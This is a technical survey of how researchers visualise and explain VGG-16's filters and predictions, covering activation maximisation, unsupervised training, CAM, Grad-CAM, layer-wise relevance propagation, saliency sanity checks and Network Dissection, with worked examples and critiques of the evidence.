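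VGG-16 lost detail more gradually than the other networks. Reconstructions from its conv5_1 to conv5_3 layers resembled those from the fifth and last convolutional layer of AlexNet and VGG-M, although VGG-16 has many more layers before conv5_1. It also kept finer details, such as the fox's eyes and nose. Its deeper layers tended to enlarge things. In one reconstruction, a monkey's eye was about 20% larger than in the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that VGG-16 represents fine textures better and therefore favours large, detailed objects.

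Comparisons between layers need some caution because the settings varied with depth. For VGG-16, C was 300 up to conv4_3, 100 at conv5_1, 20 at conv5_2 and conv5_3, and 1 after that. A lower C gives the smoothing penalty more influence, so part of the blur in the upper layers may come from this penalty. The AlexNet tests make this less worrying, since stronger penalties hardly affected how well the reconstructions matched the output of the deeper layers.

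Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the accuracy of their reconstructions only on AlexNet. For VGG-16, they judged a few example images by eye. On AlexNet, with a suitable C, the error ℓ stayed between 10% and 20% even for the deepest layers, and in most settings the network assigned more than 80% of the reconstructions to the same class as the originals. Thirteen people also compared AlexNet reconstructions made with no penalty, a weak one or a strong one, and chose the image whose content was easier to understand. These participants preferred at least a weak penalty at every layer tested and a strong one for very deep layers.

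### What the filters look like, block by block

The best-known generated pictures of VGG-16's filters may be those in *How convolutional neural networks see the world* (Chollet, 2016), a post on the blog of the Keras software library. The post includes a short program for drawing any filter in the ImageNet VGG-16. The program starts from a grey image with some noise and takes 20 steps of gradient ascent on the mean of the filter's feature map. It divides the gradient by its typical size at each step to keep the steps even, and applies no penalty for unnatural images. The post now has a note at the top describing it as "very outdated", but it is a convenient historical example because it covers every block of the network.

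In the lowest layers, the pictures showed little more than colours and edge directions. Further up, these combined into grids and spots, and then into increasingly complicated textures. In conv5_2 and conv5_3, Chollet recognised textures, such as feathers and eyes, from the objects the network had learned to classify.

Chollet also noticed that many filters, even in conv4_1, looked like copies of one another rotated by a fixed angle, typically 90 degrees. We would expect some duplication, because a network that applies each filter at only one orientation needs separate filters for horizontal and vertical stripes. He suggested that a network with rotation-invariant filters could use far fewer. But he did not count the copies, and two filters whose generated images match may still respond differently to photographs.

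The program's target also influences the pictures. Because it maximises the mean over the whole feature map, an image scores highest when the filter's pattern appears everywhere. A filter that responds to a single eye will therefore produce a field of eyes. The repetition in Chollet's pictures does not show that the filter prefers repeated patterns, and it makes any filter look more like a texture detector than it may be. (Whether VGG-16 classifies mainly by texture is a separate question, which later experiments tested with real and altered photographs.)

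Mahendran and Vedaldi instead maximised one component of a layer's output at a time. They displayed the first few filters of each layer to avoid picking only easily interpreted ones. The patterns again became complex more gradually in VGG-16 than in AlexNet or VGG-M. Patterns at conv4_3 and conv5_1 were about as complex as those in the last convolutional layer of the other two networks, and those at conv5_2 and conv5_3 were more complex.

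Greater complexity did not make the patterns easier to name. They found that some patterns resembled objects or parts of objects, but most had no obvious meaning. They explained this by suggesting that the network may represent a meaningful thing with several activations together, which fits what Yu and colleagues found for cars at conv5_3. It also suggests that galleries of feathers and eyes make the layer look tidier than it is, since people tend not to reproduce images of filters they can't name.

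### Sea snakes that nobody would recognise

Chollet also used his program to generate images for two ImageNet classes. He included VGG-16's fully connected layers and maximised the output for "sea snake". The network gave the resulting image a 99.9% probability of being a sea snake, although the image did not look like one. The image for "magpie" did not look like a magpie either, apart from some feathery texture and perhaps a beak or two. Chollet concluded that high accuracy on photographs does not mean that a network has a human-like concept of a magpie.

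Mahendran and Vedaldi's class images from the same architecture were easier to recognise. The black swan and goose had feathers and several identifiable parts, and the frog had rough skin, although the parts were scattered and fragmented. VGG-16 produced larger objects and paler colours than AlexNet and VGG-M. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the pale colours to the lack of normalisation layers, but this is not very convincing because they give the same reason for the unusually strong colours in the pictures of VGG-16's filters.

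Much of the contrast with Chollet's sea snake probably comes from two differences in method. He maximised the softmax probability, which Simonyan and colleagues had found to work poorly, and he did not penalise unnatural images. His image therefore does not fairly represent everything VGG-16 has learned about sea snakes.

It does show that an image can reach a probability of 99.9% without looking like the object. One reason, which Mahendran and Vedaldi mention when discussing similar images by other researchers, is that these networks have no "none of the above" class. The softmax has to divide all the probability among the 1,000 classes, even for an image unlike any in the training set.

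The same gradient can also change a network's classification without producing strange textures. Zhu and Cangelosi started from a photograph of a ladybird and raised its "monarch butterfly" score on ResNet50V2, a later version of ResNet-50, changing each pixel value by at most 1% of its range. After 30 steps the network classified the photograph as a monarch butterfly, although it still looked like a ladybird. An image can therefore score highly for a class whether it recognisably shows that class, is unrecognisable, or clearly shows something else.

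### VGG-16 trained without labels

A filter whose picture resembles a bird may develop even without bird labels in training. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained a VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs without using the labels. Their method, DeepCluster, groups the photographs according to the network's current outputs, using the standard clustering algorithm k-means. It then trains the network to predict each photograph's group, as if the group numbers were class labels, and repeats both steps with the improved network.

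This can work because even a network with random weights produces slightly useful outputs. A classifier that uses the last convolutional layer of a random AlexNet reaches 12% accuracy on ImageNet, against 0.1% for guessing. DeepCluster amplifies this weak signal. In tests with AlexNet, 10,000 groups gave better results than 1,000, the number of classes in ImageNet.

Caron and colleagues generated images that maximised the mean activation of filters in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16. They showed each image beside the nine photographs, out of a million from Flickr, that activated the filter most. For some filters, these photographs shared a subject or style. Other filters seemed to respond to eyes, noses, faces, fingers, arms or groups of people. ImageNet has no classes for eyes, noses or fingers, so these filters would not be class-specific even in a network trained with labels.

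They selected these filters by hand and do not say what share of the 512 looked this coherent. Their more direct remark, that some filters respond to particular classes of objects, is about an AlexNet trained in the same way. For that network, they showed the top photographs for the first 100 filters in the last convolutional layer, leaving out those that mostly showed people. This VGG-16 also differed from the original because it used batch normalisation and its input images had no colour and had been passed through a filter that emphasises edges.

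Still, the examples show that a filter can seem to detect a kind of object even when the network was trained without class labels. Objects of one kind share shapes and textures, and a network that has to tell groups of photographs apart can use these. Human choices still shaped the training data, because people had collected ImageNet by searching for its classes, in roughly equal numbers. Caron and colleagues acknowledge that this may have suited their method, which favours groups of equal size, so they also trained AlexNet on random Flickr photographs. This version did somewhat worse when they adapted it to other tasks, but better than most earlier networks trained without labels.

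Training with labels appears to add class information mostly near the top of the network, even if the pictures of the filters look similar. Caron and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the outputs of each AlexNet layer to see how much information about the ImageNet classes it held. The network trained with labels scored 6 percentage points higher than the one trained without them at the third convolutional layer (44.2% against 38.2%) and 14.4 points higher at the fifth (50.5% against 36.1%). In the network trained without labels, the fifth layer gave lower accuracy than the fourth.

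They did not run this comparison on VGG-16, but they did adapt their VGG-16 to find objects in another dataset, PASCAL VOC 2007. It scored 65.9 out of 100, close to the 67.3 of a VGG-16 first trained with ImageNet labels and well above the 39.7 of one that started from random weights. The adaptation used labelled objects and could change all the filters, so the small gap is weak evidence of how class-specific the filters were beforehand.

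### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a network's owner can make generated pictures show almost anything, even though the pictures seem to come straight from the network. They modified Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet, so that its "feather" output still responded to photographs of feathers, but activation maximisation on that output produced a picture of a doughnut.

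The trick relies on a small added classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a generated image. Let F be the original feather output, D an output for doughnuts and k a very large number. The altered output A is then

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

For a photograph, E is 1, so the large negative number makes the first term zero and A equals F. For a generated image, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. Activation maximisation starts from noise, which E classifies as artificial, so the gradient leads towards a doughnut from the first step.

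Geirhos and colleagues applied this to every output in the last layer, and top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also replace the doughnut with any picture, such as the *Mona Lisa*. In ResNet-50 they used a different method, without a classifier, to give all 512 filters of one layer almost the same picture. This method adds units that become active only when activations exceed anything a photograph produces, as they usually do during activation maximisation. Accuracy did not change.

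As far as anyone knows, nobody has tampered with the released VGG-16 in this way, and Geirhos and colleagues present the manipulated networks mainly to show what is possible. Their test of an unmodified Inception-V1 is more relevant. They generated images for its classes and compared the activations in every layer with those caused by photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

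In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the generated images scored close to 0, meaning that a generated cat activated these layers no more like a real cat than a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such images do not explain how the network processes photographs. This is a fair objection to using a class image to summarize the whole network. It is less clear whether it applies to the picture of a single filter in a middle layer, because they generated images only for the final outputs, whose classes they knew in advance.

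Suppose that a filter's activation lies between 0 and 1, and that we know exactly which images produce the lowest and highest values. Guessing 0.5 for every other image can never be wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues also prove that, for neural networks in general, no method based only on the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error. For any network, there is another with the same extremes and very different values in between. Such a method cannot even guarantee to tell correctly whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

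The proof covers the worst case, and generated pictures may be a much better guide to trained filters. But a generated picture doesn't show how strongly a filter responds to other images, which matters when deciding whether the filter belongs to a class. A conv5_3 filter whose picture shows feathers might respond half as strongly to leaves and fur, or not at all, and the picture could be the same in both cases. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using generated images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside real photographs. Their main experiments included neither a VGG network nor human participants.

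### Matching real photographs

A possible remedy is to match the distribution of activations in real photographs instead of seeking the highest activation, as *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) does. To generate an image of a class, it sorts the activations in each feature map by size for 50 photographs of that class and averages the sorted values across the photographs. It then adjusts the generated image until its sorted activations match those averages.

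Suppose a feature map with four positions has the values 5, 0, 9 and 8 for the generated image, and the sorted average for the photographs is 0, 1, 2 and 6. The program moves the 9 towards 6, the 8 towards 2 and the 5 towards 1. This leaves the image with one strong response instead of three, which discourages the repetition typical of activation maximisation.

For a filter inside the network, the program uses the image patches that activate the filter most. It also weights each activation by how much it contributes to the filter's response, so that grass behind an animal does not appear in the picture for an ear detector.

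Görgün and colleagues tested whether CLIP, a separate model that matches images with descriptions, could identify the class of each generated image. These are the shares it got right on its first guess:

| Images | From ResNet-50 | From DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| VITAL | 66.6% | 58.7% |
| DeepInversion | 29.9% | 10.0% |
| MACO | 12.9% | 9.3% |
| Fourier | 6.7% | 4.9% |

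Fourier and MACO are forms of activation maximisation that build the image from waves instead of separate pixels. MACO also fixes the strength of each wave to the strength found in natural images. DeepInversion generates images that score highly for a class and match simpler statistics of real images. ResNet-50 itself assigned 29.4% of the MACO images to the intended class, compared with 99.9% of the VITAL images.

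People also found VITAL's images easier to understand. In one study, 58 participants rated how well images fitted a class name, rated how well pictures of inner filters matched the patches that excite those filters, and described images in their own words. VITAL did best in all three tasks. For the third task, a language model compared the descriptions with the true class names, and the median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. But participants were less sure about the pictures of filters inside ResNet-50, which matter most for class-specific filters.

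VITAL's images are easier to recognise partly because the program receives real examples. A class image that matches 50 husky photographs should look like a husky, but that resemblance does not show which husky features the network needs. For inner filters, the method has the same limitation as top patches, because both start from the strongest responses and leave out the weaker ones. The study tested ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt and two vision transformers (a newer type of network without convolutional filters in most layers), but not VGG-16.

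Zhu and Cangelosi applied activation maximisation to MobileNet, InceptionV3, ResNet50V2 and a vision transformer, but also did not include a VGG. They again built the images from waves, and also shifted, scaled and rotated them at random. In MobileNet, a small convolutional network, they saw the same progression that Chollet had described in VGG-16, from edges through grids and honeycombs to fur and eyes. ResNet50V2 gave more coherent shapes, while the transformer's images were more diffuse. They suggest that larger models form more abstract features, but the four networks differ in design as well as size, so the comparison cannot establish this. They also judged the images themselves, with no human study.

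## Heat maps that explain a single prediction (from 2016)

Unlike activation maximisation, which doesn't use a photograph, a heat map shows which parts of a particular photograph led to a classifier's prediction. Two common methods compute the map at the last convolutional layer, because its feature maps still record where each pattern occurs. The fully connected layers after it mix all the positions together. Both methods also give every filter a weight for the class, which makes them relevant to the search for class-specific filters.

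### Class activation mapping

Class activation mapping, or CAM, which Bolei Zhou and colleagues published in 2016, applies to networks with global average pooling, such as GoogLeNet, ResNet and DenseNet. In these networks a class score is a weighted sum of the filters' mean activations. Let A_k(i, j) be the activation of filter k at position (i, j), Z the number of positions, and w(k, c) the weight that connects filter k to class c. Leaving out the bias, the score is

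S_c = Σ_k w(k, c) · (1/Z) Σ_(i, j) A_k(i, j)

One can add up the filters first and the positions afterwards without changing the result:

S_c = (1/Z) Σ_(i, j) M_c(i, j), where M_c(i, j) = Σ_k w(k, c) · A_k(i, j)

M_c is the class activation map. Its mean is the class score, so each position has an exact share of the score. To display the map, one enlarges it to the size of the photograph and lays it on top.

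The second formula needs one weight per filter and class, the same at every position, and only global average pooling followed by a single linear layer provides that. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers instead, so researchers had to alter it to use CAM. They replaced those layers with global average pooling and a linear layer, then retrained the network. The simplest replacement has 512 × 1,000 weights, compared with about 124 million parameters in the three original layers. The resulting map explains the altered network, whose filters may have changed during retraining, and not the released VGG-16.

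### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the need for retraining with Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. Where CAM reads a weight off the network, Grad-CAM asks how much the class score would change if the filter's activation rose slightly. A backward pass gives this derivative at every position, and the mean over all positions becomes the filter's weight:

α(k, c) = (1/Z) Σ_(i, j) ∂S_c/∂A_k(i, j)

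The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, followed by a ReLU that removes the positions counting against the class:

L_c(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α(k, c) · A_k(i, j))

In a network with global average pooling, the derivative is w(k, c)/Z at every position. Grad-CAM then gives the same map as CAM, apart from a constant factor and the ReLU.

A made-up layer with two filters and 2×2 feature maps shows the calculation for the class "husky":

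| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of filter 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Activation of filter 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Derivative of the husky score, filter 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Derivative of the husky score, filter 2 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 × filter 1 − 0.2 × filter 2 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.55 |
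| Heat map after the ReLU | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The map highlights the left half of the photograph. If the mean derivatives for the class "dogsled" are 0.1 and 0.6, the same activations give a map of 0.4 and 0.6 in the top row and 0.2 and 1.8 in the bottom row, peaking at the bottom right. Filter 1 has the higher weight for "husky" and filter 2 for "dogsled", so the ranking of the filters depends on the class.

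In VGG-16, this ranking applies to only one image. The derivatives depend on which positions max-pooling selects and which outputs of the fully connected layers are active, and both vary between images. Filter 1 could have a weight of 0.5 for one photograph of a husky and almost zero for another. In a network with global average pooling, the weights are fixed after training, but a filter with a high weight still adds nothing to a prediction if its feature map is empty.

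Averaging the derivatives also loses information. If a filter's derivative is 1 at one position, −1 at another and 0 elsewhere, its weight is zero and it adds nothing to the heat map, even though the score depends on where its pattern appears. This matters more in VGG-16 than in networks with global average pooling, where a filter's derivative is the same at every position. The max-pooling after conv5_3 passes on only one activation from each 2×2 square, so at most 49 of a filter's 196 positions can have a nonzero derivative, but Grad-CAM applies the mean to all 196.

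The enlarged map can also look more precise than it is. Each of the 14×14 positions colours a square about 16 pixels wide, but the activation there can depend on a region 196 pixels wide. A bright spot on a dog's ear marks the grid position, but the pattern that activated the filters may extend well beyond the ear. Guided Grad-CAM gives finer detail by multiplying the map by one from guided backpropagation, so it inherits that method's faults.

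### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, goes all the way back to the pixels. It treats the class score as a quantity to share out. At each layer, every activation passes its share, called its relevance, to the activations below that produced it, in proportion to their contributions:

R_i = Σ_j ( x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj ) · R_j

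Here x_i is an activation in the lower layer, w_ij is the weight connecting it to activation j in the upper layer, and R is relevance. For each j the fractions add up to one, so every layer has the same total relevance. *Beyond saliency* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a network of two inputs, three hidden values and one output. The relevances of the three hidden values add up to the output's score, and so do those of the two inputs.

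*Neural Network Interpretability With Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bhati, Neha and colleagues, 2024) breaks the calculation for VGG-16 into four steps. Suppose the lower layer has activations of 2 and 1, and the upper layer has relevances of 6 and 4. The weights from the two lower activations are 1 and 1 toward the first upper activation, and 0.5 and 3 toward the second. The forward step adds up the weighted activations, giving 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3 and 0.5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 4. The division step divides the upper relevances by these sums, giving 6/3 = 2 and 4/4 = 1. The backward step multiplies these results by the same weights and adds them up for each lower activation, giving 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 and 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. The last step multiplies these by the lower activations, giving relevances of 2 × 2.5 = 5 and 1 × 5 = 5, which add up to 10, the same total as in the upper layer.

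Dividing by the sum of the contributions produces huge shares when the contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 5 and −4.9 add up to 0.1, so a relevance of 1 splits into 50 and −49. The shares still add up to 1, but *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) calls the plain rule's maps for VGG-16 "quite disappointing" because of their size. Other rules add a small number to the denominator, which absorbs some relevance, or favour positive contributions. Bhati and colleagues use the plain rule at the output, the enlarged denominator in the higher layers and only positive weights in the lower ones, with a separate rule for the pixels.

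LRP is therefore a family of methods, and the choice of rule greatly affects the map. Gibaru and Nyiri compared several rules on the ImageNet VGG-16:

| Rule | Share of the score left with the biases | Negative share of the map | Faithfulness | Similarity of maps for the top two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rule | 92% | 50% | 0.053 | 0.76 |
| Positive contributions only | 16% | 0% | 0.431 | 1.00 |
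| Positive contributions doubled, negative ones subtracted | 32% | 20% | 0.431 | 1.00 |

The faithfulness test compared how quickly the class score fell when patches of 200 photographs were blurred from most to least relevant and from least to most relevant. A random map scored −0.001, so the plain rule was only slightly better than chance. The rule's shares add up to the class score, but only because the biases take 92% of it, so a map can conserve the score without being informative.

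For the last column, Gibaru and Nyiri took 50 photographs and compared the map for VGG-16's top-scoring class with the map for its second. A value of 1 means that both maps rank the pixels in the same order. The two more faithful rules reached 1.00 after rounding, so their maps hardly depend on which class they are meant to explain. These rules use the class only at the output layer, and the steps below it spread relevance in much the same way for every class. Sixt and colleagues had already found this problem in common forms of LRP. Such a map may cover a dog accurately without showing why VGG-16 scored "husky" above "malamute".

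### AlexNet's mistakes and VGG-16's

Li and colleagues used heat maps to study why VGG-16 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet. They computed an LRP map for the class each network chose, then passed each map through a program that predicts what stands out to human viewers, because LRP alone also highlighted many pixels outside the object.

Li and colleagues selected photographs that AlexNet got wrong and VGG-16 got right. In one, a red bus with a white stripe is parked in front of buildings. VGG-16 correctly labeled it a coach, and its heat map highlighted only the bus. AlexNet labeled it a cinema, and its map highlighted parts of both the bus and the buildings. Li and colleagues inferred that AlexNet had confused the bus with the illuminated sign above a cinema entrance. They described a similar pattern in eight more photographs, such as one of an airship and a person, and concluded that VGG-16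 is better at separating objects.

Nobody tested the cinema explanation by covering the buildings to see whether AlexNet then recognised the bus. The nine photographs also do not show how often such confusion causes AlexNet's errors. Each pair of maps explains two different classes, so the differences between the maps may partly reflect the different answers. Building pixels would be expected to support the answer "cinema", for example. Comparing maps of the "coach" score in both networks would have been fairer.

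The extra program favours patches that differ from their surroundings, so it can remove pixels that the network used. Li and colleagues tested their maps on 500 photographs with AlexNet. On average, their maps were 1.7 times as similar to a prediction of what people notice as plain LRP maps were. This test measures agreement with human attention, but a network might rely on something people overlook.

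Some other examples concern VGG-16 alone. For a photograph of a grey wolf and part of a black ox, VGG-16 predicted "ox", and the map highlighted the ox rather than the wolf in the centre. Another example compares VGG-16, trained on ImageNet, with VGG-Face, which has the same 16-layer structure but was trained on 2.6 million pictures of faces. For a picture of a girl holding a puppy, VGG-16's map highlighted the dog's face, while VGG-Face's map highlighted the girl's.

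### VGG and ResNet-50 on each other's pixels

Nyiri and Gibaru compared VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet, using their own rule, Relative LRP. It divides each contribution by the number of inputs instead of by their sum. This avoids near-zero denominators, but it conserves relevance only up to a constant factor.

Nyiri and Gibaru took 2,000 images, two per class, from Synthetic ImageNet-1K. For each image, they ranked the pixels by the absolute value of their relevance to one network. They kept a certain percentage of the top-ranked pixels, turned the rest black, and measured another network's accuracy on the result. VGG-16 and VGG-19 did well on each other's pixels, so Nyiri and Gibaru concluded that the two networks generally use the same ones. The VGG networks reached only 82% accuracy with ResNet-50's pixels, even when the images kept 99% of them. Nyiri and Gibaru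 concluded that ResNet-50 relies on different pixels.

The test that kept 99% of each image's pixels blacked out only the roughly 500, out of 50,176, that mattered least to ResNet-50. How much accuracy the VGG networks lost depends on their accuracy on the complete images. Nyiri and Gibaru assume about 90%, which would make the loss 8 percentage points. But 90% is close to VGG-16's top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, and its top-1 accuracy is about 73%.

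Nyiri and Gibaru also don't make clear which label counted as correct. They say they used the class with the highest output of "the network we use", which could mean the network that ranked the pixels or the one that classified the result. ResNet-50's answers were probably not the standard, because VGG-16 agreed with them on only 1,178 of the 2,000 complete images (59%), and removing a few pixels would hardly have raised this to 82%.

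If the loss is real, it could have other causes. Black specks scattered over an object could disturb a network more than a black patch in a corner, and the least relevant pixels may lie in different places for the two architectures. Blacking out a random 1% of pixels would have helped to separate these explanations, but Nyiri and Gibaru report no such control. The rule also works differently in ResNet-50, where they had to rescale the relevance from each skip connection before adding it to prevent artefacts in the maps.

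The agreement between predictions is easier to interpret. VGG-16 and VGG-19 predicted the same class for 1,464 images, or 73%, while each agreed with ResNet-50 on 59% to 60%, so the two VGG networks behave more like each other than like ResNet-50. That doesn't establish which pixels they use, because two networks can rely on the same dog in an image and predict different breeds. Nyiri and Gibaru also remark that ResNet-50 uses areas while the VGG networks rely on protruding or curved shapes, but they base this on looking at example maps.

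Gibaru and Nyiri later compared LRP rules within VGG-16 and within a newer network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, but did not test whether the two networks rely on the same pixels. The rule that uses only positive contributions was one of the two most faithful on VGG-16, but on ConvNeXt-Tiny it lost a median of 45% of the class score. The loss occurs where a skip connection adds two negative values, which leaves no positive contribution to receive the relevance. The most faithful rule on ConvNeXt-Tiny adjusts its treatment of positive and negative contributions to the strength of each activation. These results show how hard it would be to compare the two networks' maps, because if each network needs a different rule, a difference between the maps may come from the rules.

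### Maps from networks with random weights

A heat map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map after each step with the original. They also randomised single layers, leaving the others intact. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that stays the same in these tests cannot explain what the network learned about the classes.

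Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, although the bug that Sixt and colleagues later found had exaggerated the failure in the early layers. Multiplying each pixel by its derivative gave mixed results, as did integrated gradients, which adds up derivatives along a path from a blank image to the photograph. With random weights, both methods still showed the outline of a bird, because both multiply by the photograph's pixel values. But the signs of the values in the maps changed so much that the correlation with the original maps fell to about zero, a change that an analyst judging by eye could have missed.

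Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends somewhat on the measure. On an index that compares the local structure of two pictures, its maps from Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals after the weights were replaced as those of guided backpropagation did. The test is also easy to pass. Even a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass, since new weights would give new noise.

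Later papers disagree about how much the tests prove. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods that don't modify gradients in the backward pass produce different maps when the weights are random. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images. In its tasks, each image contains two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one determines the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that mattered, and both produced different maps for a random network, so on this evidence the test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other.

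That result compares networks trained for different tasks, so it does not resolve the doubts about guided backpropagation on VGG-16. Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues found that the map for one trained network stays nearly the same when the class changes or the last layer is randomized. A method can highlight the right object in an image with two objects and still fail to distinguish two breeds of dog.

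Adebayo and colleagues' main experiments used Inception v3 on ImageNet and two small networks on pictures of digits and clothes, so their verdict on Grad-CAM is not based on a VGG. *SUNY* (2023) randomised VGG-16 from the top layer down to check its own new kind of heat map. The maps changed considerably, though the paper illustrated this with a single photograph. The test is still used on newer architectures, such as the vision transformer in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

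### From a heat map to single filters

Even a heat map that passes every test does not show which filters produced it. In the two-filter example, the final map for "husky" is exactly what filter 1 would produce alone with a weight of 0.5, because the ReLU has removed every trace of filter 2, which counted against the class. At conv5_3 the map sums the weighted outputs of 512 filters, and very different combinations could give the same map. Learning about the filters requires looking at the separate terms before they are summed.

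Gibaru and Nyiri did this for VGG-16 with 200 photographs of cats and dogs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset. They used annotations to divide each photograph into head, body and background. They then applied the rule that uses only positive contributions to calculate how much of the relevance in each region passed through each conv5_3 filter.

The head covered 21% of the typical photograph but received 51% of the pixels' relevance. Half of the head's share of the class score passed through 24 of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer, compared with 65 filters at conv4_3. The ten last-layer filters that carried the most relevance for the head drew 76% of their relevance from it, and typically only three of them were also among the top ten for the body. VGG-16 thus seems to process heads and bodies through largely different filters in its last convolutional layer, which fits the part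 filters that Yu and colleagues had found for cars.

These medians describe parts of animals, not classes, because Gibaru and Nyiri did not group the photographs by breed. Finding out whether any of the 24 filters is specific to a single breed would require comparing its responses across many images of each class. Gibaru and Nyiri also caution that the shares are "not a causal test" of the filters.

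## Naming what filters detect in VGG-16 and four other architectures (from 2017)

Gibaru and Nyiri could tell which conv5_3 filters detected the heads of cats and dogs because the photographs came with outlines of the heads. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, applies the same idea to 1,197 labelled concepts, from colours to whole scenes. It scores how well each filter matches a concept, rather than relying on a viewer to look at a picture and call it "feathers". Researchers can then count the filters that score above a threshold and compare the counts between networks.

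### How Network Dissection labels a filter

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues first merged five labelled image collections into one, called Broden. Most of its labels for objects, parts and materials mark only the pixels they describe, while labels for scenes and textures cover the whole image. A program also gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

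To label a filter, Network Dissection runs the network on all Broden images and collects the filter's activations at every position. It sets a cut-off that only the strongest 0.5% of these activations reach. At conv5_3, which has 196 positions per image, this is about one position per image on average, although a filter may have many in some images and none in others. It then enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, interpolating between grid positions, and marks every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the cut-off.

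The last step compares the marked pixels with the outlines. If M_k(x) is the region that filter k marks in image x, and L_c(x) is the region labelled with concept c, the score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The bars stand for the number of pixels. The sums run over all images with labels in the same category as c, so a good match in a single image can't produce a high score. A filter counts as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, it gets only the label with the highest score.

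Suppose that wheels cover 1,000 pixels, that a filter marks 1,000 pixels, and that 77 pixels are in both regions. The union has 1,000 + 1,000 − 77 = 1,923 pixels, and 77/1,923 is just over 0.04. The filter therefore counts as a wheel detector, although 92% of the pixels it marked are not wheel and it left 92% of the wheel pixels unmarked. With an overlap of 400 pixels, the score would be 0.25, about the level of the best bus and aeroplane detectors in ResNet and DenseNet.

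The same threshold can be strict for concepts that fill a large part of the image. If sky covers 40,000 pixels and a filter marks 1,000 pixels, all of them sky, the score is 1,000/40,000 = 0.025 and the filter fails. IoU therefore depends on both how reliably a filter responds to something and how large that thing usually is.

Bau and colleagues report that using a different threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. So a statement such as "40% of the filters are concept detectors" means little without the threshold, but comparisons between networks are more reliable.

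### Five architectures compared

The first version of the study compared AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) added DenseNet-161 in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They dissected the end of each network's convolutional part and counted the distinct concepts its filters detected, so ten filters for "dog" add only one to the total. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet.

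Zhou and colleagues also divided the number of distinct concepts by the number of filters. By this ratio VGG came first.

| Network | Layers with weights | Final feature maps | Rank by distinct concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 152 | 2,048 | 1 |
| DenseNet-161 | 161 | 2,208 | 2 |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 512 | 3 |
| GoogLeNet | 22 | 1,024 | 4 |
| AlexNet | 8 | 256 | 5 |

The widths explain most of the disagreement between the two rankings. ResNet-152 has four times as many final feature maps as VGG-16, so it would need four times as many distinct concepts to reach the same ratio. Its ratio cannot exceed 58%, because Broden has only 1,197 concepts and the network has 2,048 final feature maps.

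In practice the number of concepts stops growing long before that. Zhou and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 filters, replaced the fully connected layers with global average pooling, and trained the network on scenes. This network detected many more distinct concepts than the standard AlexNet, with about the same accuracy. Widening the layer to 1,024 and 2,048 filters added few new concepts. Beyond some width, extra filters mostly repeat concepts already covered or match nothing in Broden, so the ratio falls.

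Something besides width must help VGG-16. AlexNet has half as many final filters as VGG-16 but still has the lower ratio, and VGG-16 covers more concepts than GoogLeNet with half as many filters.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that deeper networks have more interpretable filters. But the table gives the same order of the five networks by depth as by width, with the same two exceptions, so this comparison cannot separate the two. (For DenseNet, the width is that of the whole final stack, since a single layer would probably have too few maps for second place.)

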